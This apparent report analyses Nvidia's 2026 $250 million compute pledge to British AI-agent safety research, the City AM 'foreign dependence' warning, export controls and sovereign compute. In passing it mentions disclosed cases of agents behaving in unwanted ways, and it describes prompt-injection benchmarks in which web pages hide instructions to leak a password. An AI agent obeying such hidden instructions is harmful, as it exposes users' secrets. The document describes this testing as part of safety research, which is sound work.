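# The Foreign-Dependence Criticism of Nvidia's 2026 Pledge to UK AI Safety Research

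## Nvidia's pledge and the warning City AM reported

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's advanced AI systems, pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. British ministers welcomed the pledge. The next day City AM, a London business newspaper, reported a warning that the pledge could deepen Britain's dependence on American technology unless researchers kept control over safety standards.

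An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. While a chatbot may draft an email for its user to send, an agent may look up the address, write the message and send it, so it can act on its mistakes. Worry about agents had grown through 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, disclosed cases of agents behaving in unwanted ways, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Testing an agent properly means running it through whole tasks many times, often under simulated attack. That takes a lot of compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and test AI models. Compute is usually measured in chip-hours, with one chip-hour equal to one chip running for one hour.

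### What Nvidia promised

Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, on the day of the announcement, that Nvidia will provide $50 million of compute a year. The pledge is in kind, so researchers will get time on computers instead of cash. The computers must be in Britain and belong to Nvidia Cloud Partners, which are cloud companies in Nvidia's partner programme that rent out computing on Nvidia chips. Nvidia has yet to agree which partners will do the work, how they will set up the system and on what commercial terms, and it had contracted none of the work as of 14 October.

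Dina points out that the $250 million is the value Nvidia has put on its donation, which is not the same as a price. How much computing researchers get depends on the hourly rate behind that value. As an illustration, at $2 per chip-hour, $50 million would cover 25 million chip-hours, or roughly 2,850 chips running day and night for a year. At $4, it would cover half as many. For comparison, Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful supercomputer, has 5,400 Nvidia chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. So the pledge could add the equivalent of roughly a quarter or a half of Isambard-AI each year, depending on the hourly rate, which nobody outside the negotiations can know yet, and on which generation of chip the partners install.

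Dina also points out that Nvidia is paying for access to compute that its partners sell and that runs on Nvidia chips. Some of the gift may therefore come back to the company as demand for its products, and the pledge may cost Nvidia well under $250 million. The compute would be just as useful to a research group that has none, but the sum is a poor measure of how much Nvidia is giving up.

Nvidia has also made commitments outside Britain. Five days earlier it had pledged $1 billion over five years to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers. It announced the British pledge in the middle of a European tour on which Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, promised $2 billion of investments on the continent. The company did not say whether the British $250 million counts towards that total. Its rival AMD had pledged up to £2 billion to Britain in June,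 also over five years and also with stakes in British startups, at an event where Nvidia pledged nothing. Chip companies are competing for goodwill in several countries at once, and in-kind compute is a natural thing for them to offer.

The research under Nvidia's pledge covers secure agents, the security of open models (models that anyone can download and run) and ways of countering threats. Part of the work will use Nvidia's own agent-safety software, OpenShell and Sentry. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) adds that the programme is meant to produce reproducible evaluations, including some that involve those two products.

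### Who receives the compute

Most of the compute will go to the wider British AI safety community, and a smaller portion to two labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, and to Imperial College London. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), which follows the company's statement, gives this division, as does Dina. Nvidia has not disclosed how much each lab will get, as Radar Digital noted. The larger share is even less clearly defined, because the published accounts don't specify who belongs to the wider community or who will choose among those who ask for compute.

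Some newspapers made the pledge look narrower and simpler than it is. A summary line in IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) shows the whole amount going to three university-led groups, and lists it in pounds instead of dollars. A reader who relied on that line would overestimate the sum by about a third and miss the main beneficiary.

BOLD and SOFAIR are public projects that predate the pledge by less than four months. The British government announced both on 23 June 2026, and the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* describes their work:

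- BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, studies how AI systems could learn more efficiently, adapt to new situations and find their way around physical spaces. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford leads it, with University College London (UCL) and Imperial as partners.
- SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, looks for new designs for open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware, perhaps even ordinary consumer computers. David Barber of UCL leads it, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh.

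The two labs share up to £60 million over six years from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of the state research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). BOLD's share is £30 million, according to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. The government also promised access to public compute worth tens of millions of pounds. UKRI initially set aside about £8 million for each lab and made the rest of the money conditional on an assessment in autumn 2026. Nvidia made its offer that autumn.

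The pledge and the labs are a slightly awkward match, for two reasons. First, the June announcements present BOLD and SOFAIR as labs for fundamental AI research aimed at cheaper and more dependable systems, and don't include testing the safety of agents among their stated purposes. Second, the government founded them partly to make Britain less dependent on large technology companies. In June, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of "reducing reliance on others", Barber of depending less on a small number of model providers, and UKRI of depending less on large technology providers and remote data centres. Nvidia, the largest technology company of all, is now to supply the labs with compute. They can use Nvidia's chips to look for methods that need fewer of them without contradicting that aim, and a lab that refused every foreign chip would do very little AI research. Still, the government's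 own aim of reducing dependence is a standard for judging the gift.

The pledge expands an existing relationship between Nvidia and BOLD. In the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*, an Nvidia vice-president describes a long collaboration in which the company gave the teams behind the lab academic grants, compute and engineering support. AMD, another chip supplier, is also a partner and has signed a memorandum of understanding on compute for BOLD's researchers.

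Imperial is both a partner in BOLD and a recipient in its own right, with safety engineering and robotics as its subjects. In *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, an article for Imperial's student newspaper, Carrillo (2026) reported that a week after the announcement the college had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

### Whether the AI Security Institute is a recipient

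The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the British government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Whether Nvidia is supplying AISI matters because supplying the government's own tester would raise much stronger concerns about the company's influence.

A few reports suggest that AISI is among the recipients. The summary line of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), an Austrian agency report, describes Nvidia as supporting the institute, but the paragraph on AISI mentions only its high reputation before turning to the purposes of the compute. The News International also mentioned the institute as background, to explain how a country without a major AI developer hopes to lead in evaluating the technology. It later wrote loosely of Nvidia's effort to "partner with international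 regulators", but the recipients it listed were BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial.

The accounts closest to Nvidia's release agree with that list. Neither Dina nor Times of Oman names AISI as a recipient, and Radar Digital mentions it only as an institution the country already has. Most likely, writers mentioned Britain's best-known safety body alongside a British safety pledge, and an editor then merged the two into one sentence. AISI could conceivably draw on the share for the wider community, since no reported term excludes it, but no one has reported that it will.

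### Startups, ministers and the weeks after

On the evening of 14 October, Huang also announced in London that Nvidia planned to invest in five British startups, Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026). These are to be ordinary investments for minority stakes, with no formal connection to the compute for researchers. Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, remarked sardonically that the companies Nvidia chose in Britain and France all fit its strategic direction. That is what one would expect of a corporate investor. The investments bear on how far Nvidia's interests extend into the British AI industry, but have little to do with how anyone tests an agent.

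Narayan called the pledge a vote of confidence in British research and connected it with Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it would help British researchers lead. Narayan also hoped the donation would help build "a distinctly British AI future", Times of Oman reported. But an American company's chips, rented out by that company's partners, are an odd foundation for a distinctly British future, and a newspaper raised the point about a day later.

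The terms appeared unchanged on 22 October, when Carrillo repeated that Nvidia would provide $50 million of compute a year for five years through its cloud partners in Britain. Carrillo did not mention a chosen provider or a signed contract. Two days later, the government put £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). This did not change Nvidia's offer, but it made the offer look less like a one-off, since three American companies had now promised their own products to British safety research within a fortnight.

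### What the City AM article contains

*Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) appeared on the afternoon of 15 October. It opens with a claim, attributed to "analysts", that the pledge risks deepening Britain's dependence on American technology unless ministers ensure researchers keep control over safety standards. Two analysts then comment on the pledge before the article turns to the startups.

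The warning is essentially that of Indranil Bandyopadhyay, a principal analyst at the research and advisory firm Forrester. He told City AM that researchers "working mainly on one vendor's tooling" "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare AI systems or safeguards. One for agents might consist of a hundred web pages with hidden instructions to leak a password, scored by the share of pages on which the agent does not obey. The stack is the set of layers an AI system runs on: the data centre, the cloud operator, the chips, the software that drives the chips, the runtime (the program inside which an agent operates) and the model itself. Bandyopadhyay thinks people who build tests on one company's stack may unintentionally build that company's assumptions into the tests. If a benchmark assumes a control that only one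 runtime has, agents on other runtimes will score badly even if they are safe.

He hedged this with "mainly" and "may". In Koopman's paraphrase, he also thought the investment strengthened Britain's position in AI safety. He proposed remedies such as open publication and did not ask anyone to turn the compute down. His concern was who "sets the terms of what 'safe agents' means". Koopman reports him raising reliance on Nvidia's technology because heavy use of it could shape how researchers assess safety. In these remarks he did not argue that Britain might lose access to the technology or that it should buy less of it from America.

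Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the trading company IG, described the announcements as a co-ordinated bet on Britain as a hub for AI. He said they help Nvidia build goodwill with governments while showing a commitment to AI safety. The remark about goodwill suggests some scepticism, because it gives the company a motive other than generosity, but Beauchamp did not present that motive as a risk to Britain or give any other warning.

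The article says "analysts have warned", but its comments on the pledge include a warning from only one analyst. The headline puts "foreign dependence" in quotation marks, but neither man uses the phrase in those comments. The closest wording is Koopman's own, in the opening sentence. She may have heard more in her interviews than she had room to print, and headlines routinely put quotation marks around a paraphrase. A point made by only one person can also still be right. But the article offers only an informed opinion about benchmarks, without supporting data, and its headline is about something broader.

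### Two claims in one sentence

Koopman opens by warning that dependence on American technology will deepen unless researchers control the safety standards. But controlling the standards would not change where the chips come from. British researchers could write every standard themselves and still be unable to work without Nvidia. The warning combines a claim about dependence on technology with a claim about control over standards, and the two need separate treatment.

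One claim, about supply, is that the pledge would make British research more dependent on foreign sources, meaning that a supplier or government abroad could withdraw or change something the country needs and could not soon replace. Whether this is true depends on what the researchers would otherwise have used, how hard it would be for them to move their work elsewhere, and what happens when the five years are up.

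The other claim is that Nvidia, by supplying the compute and some of the software, would gain influence over the standards for what counts as a safe agent. The company would not need to pressure anyone, since habit and convenience might be enough.

Dependence on a foreign supplier and dependence on foreign standards could each exist without the other. A team that works only on Nvidia chips can still publish tests that run equally well on any hardware, while a team with domestically made chips might adopt an American company's benchmark without examining it. Bandyopadhyay's argument connects the two, since heavy use of one supplier's products would tilt the tests. But that effect depends on the software and the design of the benchmark, and researchers have choices there that they don't have about who makes the chips. Ownership records and contracts can show how exposed Britain is to a cut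 in supply, but they reveal next to nothing about whether a benchmark favours Nvidia. Finding that out requires running the same test on a different stack and comparing the scores.

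## Would the pledge deepen dependence on American technology?

The pledge would probably deepen dependence on American technology a little, though more because the donated computing will run out than because the chips are American. Isambard-AI already runs on Nvidia chips, so the pledge adds to an existing reliance. How much it adds depends on what researchers would otherwise have used and how quickly they could replace the donated computing if they lost it.

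### Use, dependence and lock-in

A team that uses an American product, such as Nvidia's chips, depends on it if the team couldn't find a substitute before its work suffered. If it could switch to renting another company's chips within a month, at a similar price and without much trouble, it is just a customer. *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a foreign supplier's customers may face new conditions, restrictions or refusal when geopolitics shifts.

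A lab's dependence grows with the amount of work that would stop if it lost compute and with the time needed to restart that work. Losing a tenth of its compute for a month would be an inconvenience, while losing half for two years would end projects and probably careers. The pledge deepens dependence if it makes the likely damage worse than it would have been without the pledge.

American technology also depends on other countries, including Britain. Half of each "superchip" in Isambard-AI is a processor that Nvidia built from designs by Arm, a Cambridge company controlled by SoftBank of Japan, and factories in Taiwan make the chips. CSET argues that full sovereignty over AI is out of reach for most countries and that interdependence will remain normal. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also argues that no country is completely self-sufficient. Both are right about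 self-sufficiency, but that doesn't answer the criticism. Mutual dependence protects the weaker side only if ending the relationship would also hurt the stronger side, and Nvidia would lose very little if it stopped giving British academics free compute.

Lock-in is the difficulty of moving work from one supplier's products to another's. Domestic suppliers can lock in customers as thoroughly as foreign ones, but lock-in makes foreign dependence worse by slowing the replacement of a foreign supplier. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, proposes that countries hold enough pooled compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to build the whole stack. That is a sensible standard for the pledge too, because knowing a chip's nationality isn't enough to work out what Britain could do in the month after losing access.

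### Who controls each layer

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) assess who controls a country's AI compute by how much of it is on the country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chip makers come from. They studied nine leading cloud providers, which together hold roughly 70 per cent of the world market, and found that a country can do well on one measure and badly on another.

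The census found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) with AI chips across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies run 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford work, puts the American chip makers' share above 95 per cent and lists only the United States and China as having their own suppliers.

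Britain relies less on foreign operators than the census implies, though no less on foreign chips. None of the nine providers surveyed is British, so the census could not have found a British-run region, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed useful capacity at smaller local firms. The census also covers only commercial clouds, which excludes Isambard-AI, run by the University of Bristol.

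The site is the part of Nvidia's offer least dependent on America, because the computers must be in the UK. British courts have jurisdiction over the building, and no foreign government can seize its contents. Hawkins and colleagues accept that attracting data centres can make a country's supply more secure, though the centres use electricity, water and land. But hosting the computers doesn't give a country access to them.

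The cloud operator controls access and could suspend a customer's account within minutes. Nvidia had not chosen its operators when it made the pledge. The candidates include the American company CoreWeave, which Nvidia lists as building in the government's AI Growth Zones, and two British companies, BT and Nscale, which it lists as planning data centres at three BT sites. Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and Nscale, so even a British operator might not be wholly independent of Nvidia.

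*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the share was 56 per cent. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, mix planned projects with finished ones, and lack an identified operator for 36 per cent of the value. The paper's legal point, that a state may regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, is more useful here than the percentages, because it means that both the British and American governments can regulate an American operator in Britain.

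Nvidia has limited power over chips it has already sold, because it can't repossess them, but it controls who gets new chips, how soon and at what price. If Nvidia refused to sell to British operators, they would have to turn to AMD or wait for a newcomer, and a country without a chip industry would need many years to build one.

Nvidia would keep more control over the chips' software than over the chips themselves. CUDA, the software through which most programs use Nvidia chips, remains Nvidia's product, and the company decides how long to support old hardware and on what licence terms. If Nvidia stopped updating CUDA, installed copies would keep working, but problems would develop gradually as security flaws went unfixed and new AI models stopped running on old versions.

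Nvidia also markets its products as a way to gain national control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* lists the company among five American suppliers of "sovereign" AI and says their products give countries more control over computing infrastructure, data and the local use of models. Those are real gains for a government worried about where its data go, but they don't give the buyer any say over the supply of chips.

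### What American law can reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need an export licence. It brought in a new rule on 19 November 2026, five weeks after the pledge. The rule extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand and restores older requirements for several groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Britain is not one of the five countries or in any of those groups, so a British cloud company with no large Chinese customers can go on buying Nvidia chips as before.

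Chinese customers matter because part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, of the same generation as the chips in Isambard-AI, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a British operator could buy its chips without a licence and then need one from the US government two years later, when it signs up a big Chinese client.

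A lab in Oxford can still use donated chips, but this gives it a reason to care who else rents from the same operator.

Before November, American law mostly did not restrict rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. The new rule narrows that exemption without abolishing it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that companies should not be able to get round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. Free Nvidia compute for an ally's universities fits that policy fairly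 well, so there is no particular reason to expect a cut-off now.

The policy has not been stable, however. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing tiers for the entire world. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, and the countries it added include Thailand, an American treaty ally. Britain is a much closer ally, and nobody has accused it of letting chips leak to China on any scale, but customers of American suppliers still have to plan for rules that can change within a week.

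The rule also complicates the usual advice to choose a British operator. Its licence requirement for the five added countries exempts qualifying end users with American headquarters. If BIS applied the same requirement to Britain, a British cloud company would need licences for new chips, while an American competitor in Britain might not. Although a British operator is less exposed to US government orders to American companies, it could be more exposed to a chip embargo.

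People who worry about American clouds often cite the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data they control when US authorities serve them with a valid order, even if the data are stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that China has also passed similar laws. The Act could expose a British lab's unpublished methods for hijacking agents if the lab kept them with an American operator. However, it does not authorise the US government to switch off machines or make providers refuse customers. To make American companies stop serving a particular organisation, the government would normally use sanctions, and sanctions against a British university would be extraordinary.

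### How much compute is at stake

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, Nvidia's $50 million a year would buy about 16.7 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 1,900 chips running continuously. Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips would supply 47.3 million chip-hours a year if they all ran continuously.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chip-hours a year | Chips running all year | Share of Isambard-AI's chips | Five-year total, in years of Isambard-AI |
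|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25.0 million | 2,850 | 53% | 2.6 |
| $3 | 16.7 million | 1,900 | 35% | 1.8 |
| $4 | 12.5 million | 1,430 | 26% | 1.3 |

The table treats all chips as equal, but if the partners install a newer generation, researchers will get fewer hours for the money and more work out of each hour.

Rental prices will also change over the five years. Suppose the price starts at $3 per chip-hour and falls by a fifth each year as newer chips arrive. If the contract converts each year's $50 million at that year's market price, researchers will receive about 137 million chip-hours in total. If it fixes the 2026 price, they will receive about 83 million, even though the announced sum is the same. Nvidia and its partners have yet to write that clause.

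The criticism applies more strongly to Britain's AI safety researchers than to the country as a whole. The pledge is worth about £190 million, less than 2 per cent of the British chip deal Nvidia announced in September 2025 (City AM, *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*), and it hardly changes the country's overall reliance on Nvidia. Safety research is a much smaller field. Researchers from all kinds of science share Isambard-AI, whereas the donated compute is for work on the safety and security of agents, and it may well become the largest single source of compute for academic research on that subject.

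Part of the gift could come back to Nvidia as chip sales. Suppose Nvidia negotiates a fifth off the list price and pays a partner $40 million for a year's compute. If the partner spends half of that on additional Nvidia chips, and Nvidia keeps 70 per cent of the sale as gross profit, Nvidia recovers $14 million and the gift costs it $26 million. These proportions are invented, and the result changes with them. If the partner already owned the chips and would have rented them to someone else, Nvidia makes no extra sale. If the chips would have stood idle, the partner might accept a very low price.

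If the pledge costs Nvidia little, the company would find it easier to keep up and perhaps to renew, which makes an abrupt withdrawal less likely. But in the example, the cost is low because more Nvidia chips go into British data centres, and the critics are worried about a growing stock of one company's chips.

### The argument premise by premise

The City AM article states the claim about supply without arguing for it. An argument would need three premises:

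1. The donated compute is American at the layers that matter.
2. Work done on it becomes costly to move.
3. Without the pledge, Britain would have been less dependent.

The pledge would deepen Britain's long-term dependence on American technology, because the chips and their software are American whoever runs the data centre. As the chips age, British operators might be unable to buy new ones. The short-term risk of a sudden cut-off depends on who runs the machines, which Nvidia has yet to decide. The machines will be in Britain, and only their operator can lock researchers out overnight. If that operator is British, the US government has no simple way to order it to do so.

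Most AI researchers write their programs in open frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run the same code on chips from Nvidia, AMD and several other companies. Suppose a team runs ten thousand simulated attacks on an open model to see how often it leaks a password. To move to AMD chips, the team would have to reinstall its software, fix whatever broke and repeat some of the tests, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and those small differences can change an agent's behaviour. This should take weeks at most. A team that has written its own low-level CUDA code to speed up training would need much longer, because it would have to rewrite and retune that code for the new chip.

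Research on agent safety involves more of the first kind of work than the second. The named recipients also have reasons to keep their code portable. BOLD has AMD as a second partner, and SOFAIR exists partly to find designs that run on widely available hardware. Researchers could still become dependent on particular software, since a safety test built around a control in OpenShell needs that program whatever chip it runs on. But chip lock-in looks modest, and researchers can reduce it by occasionally testing their code on another company's hardware.

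The criticism's weakest premise is that Britain would be less dependent on American technology without the pledge. The AI Research Resource (AIRR), the group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, began with one other machine, Dawn in Cambridge, whose builders chose Intel, another American company, instead of Nvidia. British public money has bought American AI chips because nobody in Britain sells an equivalent in quantity. Graphcore of Bristol once hoped to, and SoftBank bought it in 2024.

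Britain's reliance on American technology also extends well beyond research. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers behind the compute census, noted in 2023 that even the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's cloud. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, Lehdonvirta described one option as accepting dependence on the large American clouds and managing it politically. A few thousand more American chips in British data centres would not change that dependence much.

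If nobody else had paid for the compute, researchers would have had less of it. Koopman notes that such resources would otherwise be hard to fund publicly. A country that does less research on foreign machines is less dependent in a strict sense, because it has less to lose, but few people would consider that an improvement. By the same reasoning, closing Isambard-AI would also reduce the UK's dependence.

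AMD's pledge of up to £2 billion is the closest thing to an alternative, and it is nominally more than ten times the size of Nvidia's. But the two figures can't be compared as amounts of compute, because AMD's pledge has no guaranteed minimum and, according to Dina, includes stakes in startups, which give academic researchers nothing to run their experiments on.

AMD offers a second supplier. A lab that can use either company's chips can bargain, and it is much less exposed if Nvidia raises prices, drops a product or ends a gift. AMD does not protect the lab from the US government, because the export rules classify chips by what they can do and apply to both companies. It also offers little protection against a crisis in Taiwan, where contract manufacturers make both companies' best chips. Using both suppliers would reduce Britain's dependence on a single American company, but replacing Nvidia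 with AMD would leave it just as dependent on American technology.

The third premise survives these objections in one form, because the gift might discourage public spending. A minister who can point to $250 million of free compute for safety research has less reason to ask the Treasury for more, and in five years Britain might own fewer machines than it otherwise would. Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, made a related point about an earlier run of deals with American companies, warning of over-dependence on them and calling for more domestic capacity. Each deal can look harmless compared with the existing reliance, but together the deals make that reliance harder to escape. There is no sign so far that Nvidia's pledge has displaced any public money. If it did, Britain's dependence would deepen as a result of a decision by its own government.

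### Three ways of losing the compute

Whether Nvidia could legally withdraw in year three depends largely on contracts that did not exist in October 2026, because a promise to make a gift is generally not enforceable in English law unless the donor puts it in a deed or receives something in return. Jensen Huang, who made the pledge, resigned on 12 November 2026, four weeks after announcing it, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. The board said in *NVIDIA Announces CEO Transition* (2026) that it expected customer commitments to continue without interruption, but people who receive free compute may not count as customers. Still, nothing suggests that the new management wants to drop the pledge, which is tiny by Nvidia's standards.

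If Nvidia stopped at the start of the third year, researchers would lose $150 million of compute. At $3 per chip-hour, that is 50 million chip-hours, slightly more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. But the machines would still be in British data centres, and their operators would be looking for someone to rent them. Replacing the gift would cost about £38 million a year. BOLD and SOFAIR could not cover that, since their combined public grants are at most £10 million a year, but the government could budget for it. A withdrawal would hurt the labs, and some projects would probably end while officials argued over the money, but it would expose a dependence on Nvidia's generosity more than on American technology.

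If the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced chips going to Britain and was slow to grant them, chips already in the country would keep running, but operators would struggle to buy new ones, including AMD's. The shortage would affect the next public supercomputer and every commercial data centre as well as the donated compute. Money would not solve such a shortage, so it is a much better example of foreign dependence than a withdrawal by Nvidia.

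The pledge would hardly have caused the embargo, though. If Britain had turned the gift down in 2026, it would face the same embargo with fewer chips already installed. The pledge could make the embargo worse only if an American company operated the chips. Richardson and colleagues argue that the US government can use operators to restrict the use of chips already installed abroad, which export controls cannot do. If CoreWeave ran the donated machines, a US government order might stop British researchers from using them, even though the machines were in Britain. A British operator with no American parent would be harder for the US government to compel. The choice of operator is therefore the only decision about the pledge that would matter much in an embargo, even allowing for the risk that a British company would find it harder to buy new chips.

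Such a restriction seems unlikely. It would contradict the US policy of spreading American technology, and a US government willing to impose it would also be threatening banks, hospitals and the intelligence services. Whether safety researchers accept free compute has little effect on how likely it is.

*The pledge ends in 2031 as planned.* This is by far the most likely of the three, since it only requires everyone to do what they have said. Research groups will have spent five years planning experiments, hiring staff and training students on the assumption that they have about 1,900 extra chips. When the compute stops, they will have to find the money to replace it, shrink their work or move it elsewhere. Renting from the same operator will be easiest, because the data and software will already be there. Nvidia may also offer to renew, perhaps on different terms, and researchers with no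 other source of compute will find it hard to refuse.

The pledge could leave Britain more dependent than before by creating demand that only Nvidia is ready to meet. Unlike a cutoff caused by an embargo, the end of the gift has a known date, so researchers and ministers have five years to arrange an alternative. But Isambard-AI, which came into full service in the summer of 2025, will be six years old in 2031, an age at which supercomputers are usually due for replacement. The government may therefore have to pay for a new public machine just as the donated compute runs out.

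## The British debate over sovereign compute

In British politics, "sovereign compute" means compute over which the country has some control, but people disagree about how much. Some are content with a data centre in Britain. Others want British owners, British chip designs or a choice of suppliers. Nvidia's donated machines will be in Britain, but it is less clear whether they will meet any of the stricter standards. When the government replaces Isambard-AI, perhaps in 2031, ministers will almost certainly call the new machine sovereign, whoever makes its chips.

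### Rival meanings of "sovereign"

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, comes closest to an official definition of sovereign compute. According to Newstex's *UK government betting big on AI*, Clifford distinguished three kinds of compute. The public sector owns or allocates sovereign compute, private companies own and run domestic compute, and Britain gets international compute from overseas through agreements with other countries. Ministers kept to this usage in their response to the plan, listing public spending on sovereign compute separately from more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres.

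The law firm Wiggin describes sovereign compute as compute that the public sector owns, allocates or both. Private cloud companies will own the machines Nvidia is donating, so in Clifford's terms the machines are domestic. But by Wiggin's description, they would arguably become sovereign if UKRI or another public body decided which researchers could use them. Nobody has yet said who will make that decision.

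Foreign suppliers tend to stress location. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that customers could keep their data in Britain, and presented this as an answer to worries about using its products in government. *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, a policy brief from a University of Cambridge initiative on AI, calls it debatable how much control this gives Britain, because OpenAI is still subject to American law.

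Industry groups usually use "sovereign compute" to mean compute owned by British companies rather than by the public. A public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI does little for a British cloud company looking for customers, and ministers would have no direct say over who uses that company's data centre.

The Council for Science and Technology, an expert body that advises the prime minister and cabinet, has argued that Britain should design its own AI chips. In July 2025 it made six recommendations, published by the government as *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), which covered training for chip designers, finance for their companies and access to the technology they would need. That November the UK government (2025) promised to be a "first customer" by spending up to £100 million on British AI chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence. The sum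 is about half the stated value of Nvidia's pledge. Foreign factories would still have to make the chips, because no British factory can produce advanced ones.

Others care more about having alternative suppliers than about the suppliers' nationality. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain pool technology with other countries, and calls attempts at self-sufficiency hopeless. Its example is the government website GOV.UK, whose code friendly governments have copied and adapted. Chatham House is a foreign-policy think tank and doesn't sell technology.

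| | In Britain | Public ownership or allocation | British chip design | More than one chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Yes | Yes | Partly, through Arm | No |
| Isambard-AI and Dawn together | Yes | Yes | Partly, through Arm | Yes, Nvidia and Intel |
| Nvidia's donated compute | Yes | Only if a public body allocates it | Partly at most | No |

Isambard-AI, Britain's best public supercomputer, does not use British AI chips or give Britain a choice of suppliers. Anyone who rejects Nvidia's gift for those reasons would therefore have to reject Isambard-AI too.

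### What advisers and industry want

In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, asking for a national AI sovereignty plan. The letter became public on 19 October, five days after Nvidia's pledge, but the Council had written it before the pledge and was not responding to it. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), the letter defined AI sovereignty as enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet Britain's goals, capture economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure. By that definition, a country could import every chip it uses and still be sovereign, provided its suppliers had good reason not to exploit its dependence on them.

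The Council feared that Britain would become a "high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology, as Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*. It asked ministers to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of co-ordinating investment, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also wanted public services to try out British models while keeping access to the best foreign ones, and suggested setting aside time on national supercomputers for the trials. Unless public capacity grows, these trials would leave less supercomputer time for other users, and safety researchers would need Nvidia's compute more.

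The Council also said the government needed a clear view of "where dependence is acceptable". Ministers were still collecting the information they needed to decide. In March 2026 DSIT told Parliament that it had not centrally assessed what the American CLOUD Act meant for government data, Computer Weekly reported. A month later Narayan (2026) wrote to Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, that a new team was working out which technology suppliers public services depended on. The Council has no product to sell, though scientists would benefit from some of the spending it recommends.

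The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in July 2026 that the government had no framework for technology partnerships and that even allies could cut off Britain's access to technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). The US government had just provided an example by restricting access to advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days, according to Information Matters' newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

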